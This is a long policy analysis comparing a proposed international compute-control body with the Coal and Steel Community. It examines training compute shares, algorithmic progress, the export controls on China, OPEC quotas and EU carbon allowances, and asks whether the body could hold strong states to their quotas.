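A steelworks kept a limited stock of coal, so if deliveries had stopped, it would have had to shut down within weeks, and its customers would soon have run short of steel. A limit on all compute could have a similar effect on a business that runs on AI. But most of the proposals limit only training, so the body would be withholding improvements to AI that nobody has yet.

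Training takes up less of the world's compute than the size of the AI companies might suggest. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent an estimated third or less of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest on R&D. Sastry and colleagues, who covered many more users than these two companies, found that inference already took most AI compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

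Companies also use R&D compute for much more than training the models they release. They run small experiments, generate artificial data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on the final runs with spending on all R&D compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for about 10 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese.

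These figures allow a rough calculation. If the leading developers used half of the world's AI compute, spent half of that on R&D, and put a tenth of their R&D compute into final runs, the final runs would take

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 2.5\%$$

of the world's AI compute. A high ceiling, which affects only the largest runs, would directly touch no more than about that much. A low one, such as the $10^{24}$ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would also stop many of the experiments.

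A company that lost the right to train models might make more money for the first few months, because it could move chips from research to serving customers, who already want more than it can supply. A steelmaker that lost its quota from the Commission would have lost income immediately.

The loss comes later, and it grows. Epoch AI finds that the amount of AI compute added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total has kept a similar pace, growing 2.6-fold in the latest year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a state whose compute stays frozen for two years ends up with

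$$\frac{1}{2.5^2} = 0.16$$

or 16 percent of what it would have had. Faster growth makes the same freeze more severe. Total capacity grew 3.3-fold a year on average from 2022 until the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Growth without a freeze | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
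|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (all AI compute, recent pace) | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold (all AI compute, average since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 5-fold (leading training runs) | 20% | 4% | 1% |

The effect of a freeze depends heavily on whether it applies to the rate of production or to the total amount of compute. If the total has been growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year, a year's production at today's rate equals about 92 percent of all the compute that exists. If the body let chipmakers keep producing at that rate but no faster, the total after two years would be 2.83 times today's level, against 6.25 times without the limit. The world would then have 45 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, which is nearly three times as much as under a freeze on the total.

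If we put 16 percent into the earlier formula and again assume a cost share of 5 percent, the loss is 6 percent of output with an elasticity of 2 and 21 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. These estimates are probably too high for a freeze that lasts for years. Factories in the 1950s already had boilers and furnaces built for coal, whereas businesses that never received the extra compute would not have come to depend on it and would have spent the money on something else. Better algorithms would also make up for some of the missing chips.

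A growing loss would help a body gain leverage, since the pressure would increase without any further decision. In a coal shortage, by contrast, new supplies would sooner or later have weakened the High Authority's position. But forgone gains are hard to see. A medicine that a model would have helped to discover two years from now is less visible than the unsold coal and the miners on short time that Belgium's minister could point to in 1959. Governments may give way less readily to a loss that their voters do not feel.

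### Is compute a general-purpose input?

The argument that a compute body would be very powerful usually rests on the claim that nearly every activity will need compute, as nearly every activity once needed coal. Economists require more than wide use before they call something a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three characteristics of such a technology: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and it keeps improving. They think AI has all three. People and firms are adopting it quickly, new chips and coding tools have followed, and the models keep getting better.

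But the same paper finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI has had little effect on productivity so far, and the recent improvement in US productivity mostly began before generative AI. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting gains later. A body that took control of compute now would therefore do so before compute had gained most of its economic importance, whereas coal was already indispensable when the High Authority began work.

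Even if everyone comes to need AI, they will not all need the same compute, which is a second weakness in the claim. Barczentewicz points out that people can run many useful models on anything from an old gaming card to a cluster costing millions of euros. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of the best chips working together, and using one through the internet requires its owner's consent. A body that controlled only the large clusters would have little leverage over a hospital that reads scans with a small model on its own machines.

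Coal also came in grades, so the High Authority's threat to ration coking coal in 1953 could worry steelmakers without affecting households that burned other fuel.

### When frontier training is worth more than it costs

Cost is an especially bad measure of compute's value at the frontier. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. A ban on those runs would have saved a tenth of the money but made much of the rest pointless, because the experiments were mainly meant to find out how to train the final model. More experiments could not have replaced the missing runs, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is low.

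A company also pays for a training run once and can then copy the trained model for every customer. The run costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so its cost is no guide to the model's value.

Rivalry makes a share of the quota worth even more. Customers pay heavily for the best model, and Barczentewicz argues that the gap in value between the best and the merely good has been widening. According to SemiAnalysis figures he quotes, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $44 billion by the following spring, while its gross margin on inference rose from under 40 percent to over 70 percent. A company that had to skip a generation of models while its competitors did not could lose most of its business, but it would lose much less if a uniform cap held them all back. Similarly, each of two states that fear each other's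 armies may care little about a delay that applies to both but a great deal about one that applies only to itself. Individual quotas would therefore give the body a stronger threat than a common cap would.

Training would matter most if AI sped up the development of its own successors. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research in general. Their examples include OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. Suppose a laboratory needs ten months to produce its next model, and each new model then shortens the wait for the following one by a fifth. It finishes three generations in

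$$10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4 \text{ months.}$$

A rival that has to wait ten months before it starts has had only 14.4 months of work by then, so it has finished one generation and is just over halfway through the second. It was one generation behind when it started and is now almost one and a half behind, though the body has taken no further action against it. If every generation took ten months, the gap would have stayed at one.

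Governments can only forecast what a training quota will be worth, which makes it an odd thing to bargain over. An Italian minister in 1953 could work out roughly what another million tonnes of coal would do for the country's factories, but a government that wants a larger training quota has to put a value on a model that does not exist yet. It would concede almost nothing if it expected only a slightly better chatbot, but might concede a great deal if it expected a decisive military advantage.

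## Can firms and states get by with less of the controlled compute?

Between 1950 and 1970, coal fell from roughly three quarters of Western Europe's energy supply to less than a third, while oil rose from little more than a tenth to well over half. Railways gave up steam, households changed their boilers and power stations burned more oil, though blast furnaces still needed coke. Withholding coal could have halted most of an economy in 1950, but only its steelworks and some of its power stations by 1970. The High Authority kept its legal control of coal as coal became less important, but the Treaty of Paris gave it no power over oil, most of which came from outside the Community.

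Coal's share of energy fell by 4 or 5 percent a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by two thirds a year or more. This faster decline does not necessarily mean that control of compute will lose its value faster than control of coal did. A power station that switched to oil no longer needed coal, but a developer with a better algorithm still needs chips to run it on, and usually wants as many as before.

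### Better algorithms and better data

Algorithmic progress means new methods that let a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Most estimates concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual figure is a threefold reduction each year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a guess of somewhat less than threefold for pretraining alone and about 4.5-fold with later stages of training included. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) range from threefold to 60-fold.

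| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a firm that lost 90 percent of its training compute would regain its old capability in about two years. This assumes that improvements would keep arriving at the same speed and would work just as well with much less compute, and neither is certain.

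Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which the efficiency gains grew as models used more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, might make a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP four times as efficient. If a cap pushed developers back to smaller runs, they would therefore lose some of the gains they already have.

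The effect is probably smaller if compute merely stops growing. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP one year and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ the next. Its old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. At the old scale, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

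Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains at a very small scale. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Public recipes may have lagged behind what the companies used, and the tests were easy. Still, one would expect a figure this far below the usual estimate if algorithms help small runs less.

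The large role of data is a problem for a compute body. Even if it rationed every chip, it could not control a text dataset that anyone can download.

### Would researchers still make the discoveries?

A cap could also slow research, because researchers test new ideas by training models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries needed. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

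The study lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. One, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

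Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under different compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unregistered. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Half is a bigger loss than it sounds, however, because improvements multiply. Suppose that all 36 innovations mattered equally and that together they reduced the compute needed threefold each year. Half of them would reduce it by

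$$\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$$

times a year. After five years the compute needed would have fallen 16-fold instead of 243-fold. In reality some innovations mattered far more than others, and the transformer was one of the cheap ones.

The study could understate or overstate the compute that innovations require. It counts only the experiments in the original papers, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at a larger scale. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully or run the same chips for longer. Excluding innovations that took almost no FLOP, the compute used for each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap near that level might slow progress.

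### What a sudden fall in loss can show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

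A company can lower its model's loss by finding better methods or by using more compute, and the loss alone doesn't show which it did. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*), thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at about the same time. If so, the resulting improvement is poor evidence that developers can get by with less compute, because OpenAI was using more.

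The slow years before the jump may matter more here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models still became much more capable through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Both also take compute, but a body that monitored only the size of pretraining runs would have seen little change. The curve may be unreliable, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of code, and Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

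Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would still apply to a developer that needed only a tenth of the compute to reach it, while a FLOP ceiling would not. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in reply, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into units differently and use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. An international body would have to decide which scores counted as equal, which would give it more discretion than counting FLOP.

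### Chips outside the body's control

A developer short of permitted compute might look for other hardware. Chips last for years, so a state can build up a stock before a treaty takes effect. World AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a state that grew at that pace during a year of negotiations would join with two and a half times the compute it had when they began. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might stockpile on purpose, and might refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centres.

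Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. But even a small untracked share can be a large number of chips. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the 1.5 percent that Plan A would leave untracked would come to 300,000, and training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000. The untracked chips would probably be spread across many owners and places, which would make it somewhat harder to train one model on them. This offers less protection than it used to, because companies and smaller groups keep getting better at training a model across separate sites.

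New chips are easier to control than old ones because few factories can make them and new ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, with limited results so far. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On that projection, Huawei's output would still grow by a quarter if Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold between those years. If China stayed out of a global limit on chip production, Huawei's chips would matter more, because Nvidia's output would no longer outgrow Huawei's.

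States can also do without training their own models. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so a government with a copy of someone else's model needs no training quota until that model becomes outdated.

### Evidence from the export controls on China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so China is the closest thing to an experiment in withholding compute.

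Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the leading American systems were at least several months ahead of China's best. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot attracted attention with Kimi K3, which approached the leading American models even though Moonshot had comparatively little compute, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

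Moonshot may have had more chips than the rules allowed, so its Kimi K3 model may not show that good researchers can manage with fewer. In *White House*, a report for the news site The Next Web, Stan (2026) writes that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, which means training its own model on their answers. Nvidia's head disagreed.

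Since 19 November 2026, a new American rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people familiar with its plans cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The model is late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a similar outlook for the whole industry.

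Suppose Chinese models are six months behind now, and the time between their releases doubles while each release brings the same improvement as before. Chinese developers would then make one year's progress in the next two years and end up roughly 18 months behind. They would lose less ground if they used the extra time to make each release a bigger improvement.

Anthropic concludes from this record that a lack of compute is what holds China back. It believes Chinese laboratories keep up only by smuggling chips, renting compute abroad and distilling American models, and that if the United States stopped all three, it could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and has lobbied for the controls. But the delay at Z.AI and the longer gaps that Moonshot expects fit the conclusion well.

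Barnett's study of past innovations, by contrast, suggests that the hardware already in China is probably enough for the experiments that produce new algorithms, so export controls are unlikely to slow that kind of progress. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.4 in the same month as its delay. GLM-5.4's new design lets a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) match models with two or three trillion. A company under the controls can therefore develop new algorithms and still lack the chips to train its largest model on time.

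The Chinese case may be a misleading guide for a compute body because China always had somebody ahead of it. Distillation requires a better model to copy from, and renting chips abroad requires a country with chips to spare. If a uniform cap held everyone to the same level, no laboratory would have a much better model for the others to copy. Under individual quotas, a state with a small quota could still learn from one with a large quota, so it would be harder for the body to keep any one state behind.

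### Why better algorithms may not reduce the need for compute

Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". In the simplest version of this idea, what a developer can achieve depends on its effective compute, $E$, which is the amount of physical compute, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, $A$:

$$E = A \times C$$

Suppose one state has 100 units of compute, another has a quota of 10, and the algorithms available to both become three times as efficient each year.

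| | State with 100 units | State with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute now | 100 | 10 |
| After 1 year | 300 | 30 |
| After 2 years | 900 | 90 |
| After 3 years | 2,700 | 270 |

Shortly after the second year, the rationed state can do everything its rival can do today, though it is still ten times behind. A tax office that wants a model as good as today's best can wait, but an army that fears the other state's army gains nothing from an improvement they share. Compute's elasticity of substitution (how easily other inputs can replace it) is therefore fairly high for anyone with a fixed target and a few years to spare, and close to zero for anyone competing with a rival.

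The same reasoning gives an estimate of China's position. One study cited by Anthropic finds that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute. If both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year and their algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, and a country with an eleventh of the chips is behind by

$$\frac{\ln 11}{\ln 7.5} \approx 1.2 \text{ years,}$$

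or about 14 months. This is near the bottom of Anthropic's range. It would be less if China developed better algorithms than the Americans and kept them secret.

Some algorithms even make a large quota more valuable. Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. Very large training runs tend to fail because memory runs out or the calculations become unstable, and much research has gone into preventing this. A developer with a small quota never runs into most of these problems, so it gains little from solutions to them.

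Research also uses compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and the link becomes closer as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Economic models of this process often depend on a ratio that Davidson describes:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

If $r$ is above 1, AI systems that improve their own algorithms could keep speeding up progress without any new chips. If it is below 1, progress slows as good ideas become harder to find. A body that froze the world's compute would lose control fairly quickly in the first case and could keep it much longer in the second. Estimates of $r$ may be too high, because they come from years when growing training runs made new algorithms look better, but Davidson expects the error to be small. A limit on training alone would not restrict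 AI systems that do research, because running a finished model counts as inference.

### Thresholds that have to keep falling

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, describes how a limit on training compute would weaken over time. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding the limit. If those models become dangerous, the body has to lower the limit. Eventually developers could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the limit further would no longer help.

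Suppose a dangerous model would take $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today. The largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the draft treaty is sixteen H100s, which perform about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year at half their top speed. The compute needed would have to fall 200-fold before such a cluster could train the model in a year.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until an unregistered cluster is enough |
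|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years |

These times may be too short, because many improvements work less well in small runs. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and Barnett thinks governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it.

The High Authority had no way to respond when its customers turned to oil, because its powers covered only coal and steel and all six governments would have had to ratify an extension. A compute body could follow its customers by registering smaller clusters. It would start with a few companies that own enormous data centres. If the threshold fell to sixteen H100s, it would also have to inspect university departments and medium-sized firms. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, it would have to monitor private homes. Barnett thinks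 control through compute would probably be infeasible in that case.

Each step would bring more people and more of the economy under the body's authority and give more people a reason to oppose it. Barnett expects that societies will come to depend on AI, that AI companies will lobby against limits, and that major powers may refuse inspections of sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but those inspections didn't extend to universities. In 1959 three governments would not even let the High Authority limit coal output.

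The voting rules would matter a great deal because, under the draft treaty, a ceiling stays where it is if the United States and China disagree. As algorithms improve, an unchanged ceiling allows more capable models every year, so a government that wanted looser limits would only have to block every change. The treaty could lower the ceiling automatically, but somebody would have to choose the rate. If the ceiling fell threefold each year while algorithms improved tenfold each year, it would be about 11 times too high after two years.

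The body could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if a halt were to last more than a few months, and suggests that governments keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is more practical than it sounds because only a fairly small number of people can advance the frontier. It would still be a much more personal form of control than any in the Treaty of Paris, which let inspectors examine a steelworks' furnace logs but not question its metallurgists about their ideas. It would also fail if AI systems could do the research without these people.

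If someone trained a dangerous model despite a limit on training, the limit would no longer be enough. Nobody can yet prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone, and a few chips could run a copy. The body would have to monitor inference as well, down to quite small clusters. That would give it authority over most of the world's AI activity, but only if governments let its inspectors in.

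## Could the body hold the strongest states to their quotas?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a compute body would need the United States to obey it. No member of the Coal and Steel Community dominated coal and steel to that extent. Two other quota systems give some idea of what might happen. OPEC has set oil quotas since 1982, and its members have usually exceeded them. The European Union has limited carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and its limits held even after two member states beat the European Commission in court.

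### OPEC's oil quotas

OPEC decides by consensus, so any member can block a quota it dislikes. OPEC also cannot fine a member that exceeds its quota. In a 2014 article, "The Emperor Has No Clothes", the political scientist Jeff Colgan used four tests to examine whether OPEC restrains its members' production.

He first compared each country's output in the five years before it joined with that in the five years after. If OPEC restrained its members, their output growth should have slowed when they joined, but it continued at almost the same rate.

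He then compared production with the quotas, month by month, from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 percent of the time. The nine main members exceeded theirs by 10 percent, or about 1.8 million barrels a day. When a country stayed within its quota, it was often because of a strike or an accident.

Widespread cheating doesn't prove that the quotas had no effect, because OPEC might have expected cheating and set the quotas lower to compensate. Output would then still have risen and fallen with the quotas. But in his third test, Colgan found that changes in the quotas explained less than 2 percent of the monthly changes in the main members' output.

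Colgan's last test compared how quickly 42 oil-producing countries used up their reserves between 1980 and 2010. OPEC members used theirs more slowly, but once he allowed for the size of their reserves, investment risk, war and sanctions, membership made no statistically significant difference. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his model predicted, a gap that could have arisen by chance. In 2009 that gap was 1.6 million barrels a day, or 2 percent of the world market.

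Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Colgan had gone too far. In their exchange, Levi and Colgan, in *Does OPEC Matter?*, disagree about three things:

- Levi suspected that some members neglect their investment climate because they have already decided to hold back production. If so, by allowing for investment risk Colgan removed part of OPEC's effect. Colgan replied that leaders in Nigeria, Venezuela and Iraq had repeatedly said they wanted to produce more.
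- Colgan thought 1.6 million barrels a day would raise the long-run price by a few percent at most. Levi pointed out that the figure is an average over decades and could hide short periods when OPEC had a large effect.
- Levi argued that the output of minor members shows little about the Gulf states at OPEC's core, which are the ones most people believe hold back.

Later research also challenges Colgan. Site Selection's *Cause and Cartel Effect* describes a study by the economists John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker, who used data on 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014 and concluded that OPEC had distorted where the world's oil came from. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that OPEC has no effect at all. It fits better with Levi's view that a few Gulf states held back their cheap oil, which Saudi Arabia might have done without any quota. Colgan's own results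 allow for this, since Saudi Arabia showed the strongest sign of restraint, though it was not statistically significant.

An OPEC member that finds its quota too tight can also leave. The United Arab Emirates did so on 1 May 2026, after 59 years. By September it was producing 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). One analyst told Reuters that leaving had clearly helped. Another mainly credited the country's willingness to restart exports early during the war with Iran, and the state oil company disputed the figures without offering others. But the UAE left to produce more than its quota, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, and it would have had little reason to leave if the quota had never restrained it.

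Colgan thinks states stay in OPEC largely for the prestige. Membership was associated with diplomatic representation from about nine more countries, roughly the same effect as having nuclear weapons. A compute body could likewise attract members and look important while its strongest members built as many data centres as they had already intended. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they would have to know how much those states would have built without the body.

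### Carbon allowances in the European Union

Under the EU's scheme, a power station or factory must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Firms can buy and sell allowances. Until 2012 each government decided how many to issue and submitted its plan to the European Commission, which could reject a plan that broke the criteria in EU law.

Poland wanted to issue 284.6 million allowances a year for 2008 to 2012. The Commission limited it to 208.5 million, 26.7 percent less, and cut Estonia's plan by 47.8 percent. At 14 euros each, roughly the price in autumn 2009, the allowances the Commission refused Poland would have been worth more than a billion euros a year.

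Both countries sued, and both won in September 2009. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 29 March 2012* (2012) explains why the lower court ruled for Poland. The Commission had replaced Poland's data with its own and set a ceiling itself, when the law allowed it only to check the plan and accept or reject it. The Commission appealed with the support of Denmark and Britain and lost again, as Landmark Chambers' *European Court dismisses Commission's appeal in Case C-504/09 Commission v Poland* reports.

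But Poland never issued the extra allowances. After the first ruling, the European Commission announced that the original plans had not taken effect and that neither country could issue more allowances until it had made a new decision. In December 2009 it rejected Poland's plan a second time, without naming a figure it would accept. The following April, according to EUbusiness' *EU greenlights Polish CO2 emissions allocation plan* (2010), Poland submitted a new plan for 208.5 million tonnes a year, the same total the court had said the Commission could not impose.

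Poland may not have given up much, because the recession had reduced industrial emissions. But delay also hurt Poland more than it hurt the Commission, since Poland could issue no extra allowances and its companies could not plan until the two sides agreed. The High Authority would have had a similar advantage over ministers who could not agree on how to share out coal.

The governments had meanwhile agreed, in December 2008, to replace the national totals with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. The law lowered this cap by a fixed amount each year. These changes made the limit much firmer but left the Commission with less to decide. Poorer members received extra allowances to auction, which helped win their consent.

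The EU could enforce its limits in ways that OPEC could not. Poland challenged the Commission in a court that both sides obeyed. It was also due to receive about 67 billion euros in EU regional aid between 2007 and 2013, so it had much to lose from a serious break with the EU. National authorities collected the fines from firms. From 2008, a firm paid 100 euros for each tonne of emissions it had not covered with an allowance and still had to hand in the missing allowance, so cheating cost several times more than buying one.

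The United States and China have no court whose orders both obey, and neither depends on money from an international organisation. The closest substitute would be American law. A handful of American companies own most of the chips, and if Congress wrote the quotas into law, American courts could fine those companies for exceeding them. But a later government could abandon the quotas, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

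### Why West Germany said yes in 1951

West Germany was the Community's largest producer, with about half of its coal and nearly two-fifths of its steel. But the six members together made only about half as much steel as the United States.

West Germany also had a poor alternative to joining. The Allies limited its steel output to 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an international authority for the Ruhr decided how much coal it had to export. The Allies agreed to end these controls when the Schuman Plan took effect. Konrad Adenauer's government therefore had an unusually strong reason to hand over control of its heavy industry, because joining would replace restrictions that applied only to Germany with the same rules that France accepted.

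The United States wanted the plan to succeed, though it was not asked to put its own steel industry under the High Authority. It could help in ways that none of the six member states could. It had troops in West Germany, was paying for much of Western Europe's recovery, and later lent money to the High Authority.

China's position today is a little like West Germany's in 1951. Other countries restrict its access to chips, and a treaty could lift those restrictions if China accepted compute limits that also applied to the United States. But foreign armies occupied West Germany, whereas China has nuclear weapons and its own chip industry, so it can refuse such a treaty much more easily.

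None of the Coal and Steel Community's six members was in the position the United States would be in under compute quotas. The United States helped make the Community possible from outside, but here it would have to play that role while also being the member with the most to give up.

### Who has the chips

Estimates of each country's share of compute depend on what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of 500 large systems, attributes about 75 percent of their total performance to the United States and 15 percent to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by the country where they ended up, including those China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts them by owner.

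| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known large AI systems, spring 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by destination since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects European AI data centres, most of them in the Nordic countries, to draw about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

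The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its numbers for China cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. The estimate by owner leaves out smuggled chips. By the end of 2025, China may have received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of its total compute. If inspectors could not narrow that range, the United States would not know whether China was obeying a quota.

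A treaty would also have to settle whose quota a chip counts towards. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, its chips could count towards the American quota, based on ownership, or Norway's, based on location. Counting by location would benefit the United States, since its companies could expand abroad, and would give host countries a reason to guard their own quotas.

The supply of new chips depends on more countries than their use does. American companies design most of them, and Nvidia's chips alone account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. But TSMC makes almost all the leading chips in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC has also begun production at its plants in the United States. The Netherlands supplies the lithography machines, South Korea most of the memory, and Japan many of the materials and other tools. The US House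 Select Committee on China concluded that the United States and its allies still control the most important points in this supply chain.

In principle, then, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could enforce a quota against the United States by refusing to make or equip its chips, but it is very hard to imagine them doing so. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. American firms also make some of the tools that chip factories need, so the United States could stop production in return. Even if all four countries went ahead, American data centres would keep running for years on the chips they already had.

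China is much easier to pressure. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. Huawei already produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does, and that fraction could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

### Why would Washington share a power it already has?

The American government already decides which chips China may buy. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The government can change its licensing rules without asking anyone. If it gave the decision to an international body, it would have to persuade other members first, and the body might one day use the same power on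 American companies.

In exchange, the United States would get a promise of Chinese restraint. That promise is worth less than it seems, because export controls already slow China down and cost the United States only lost sales.

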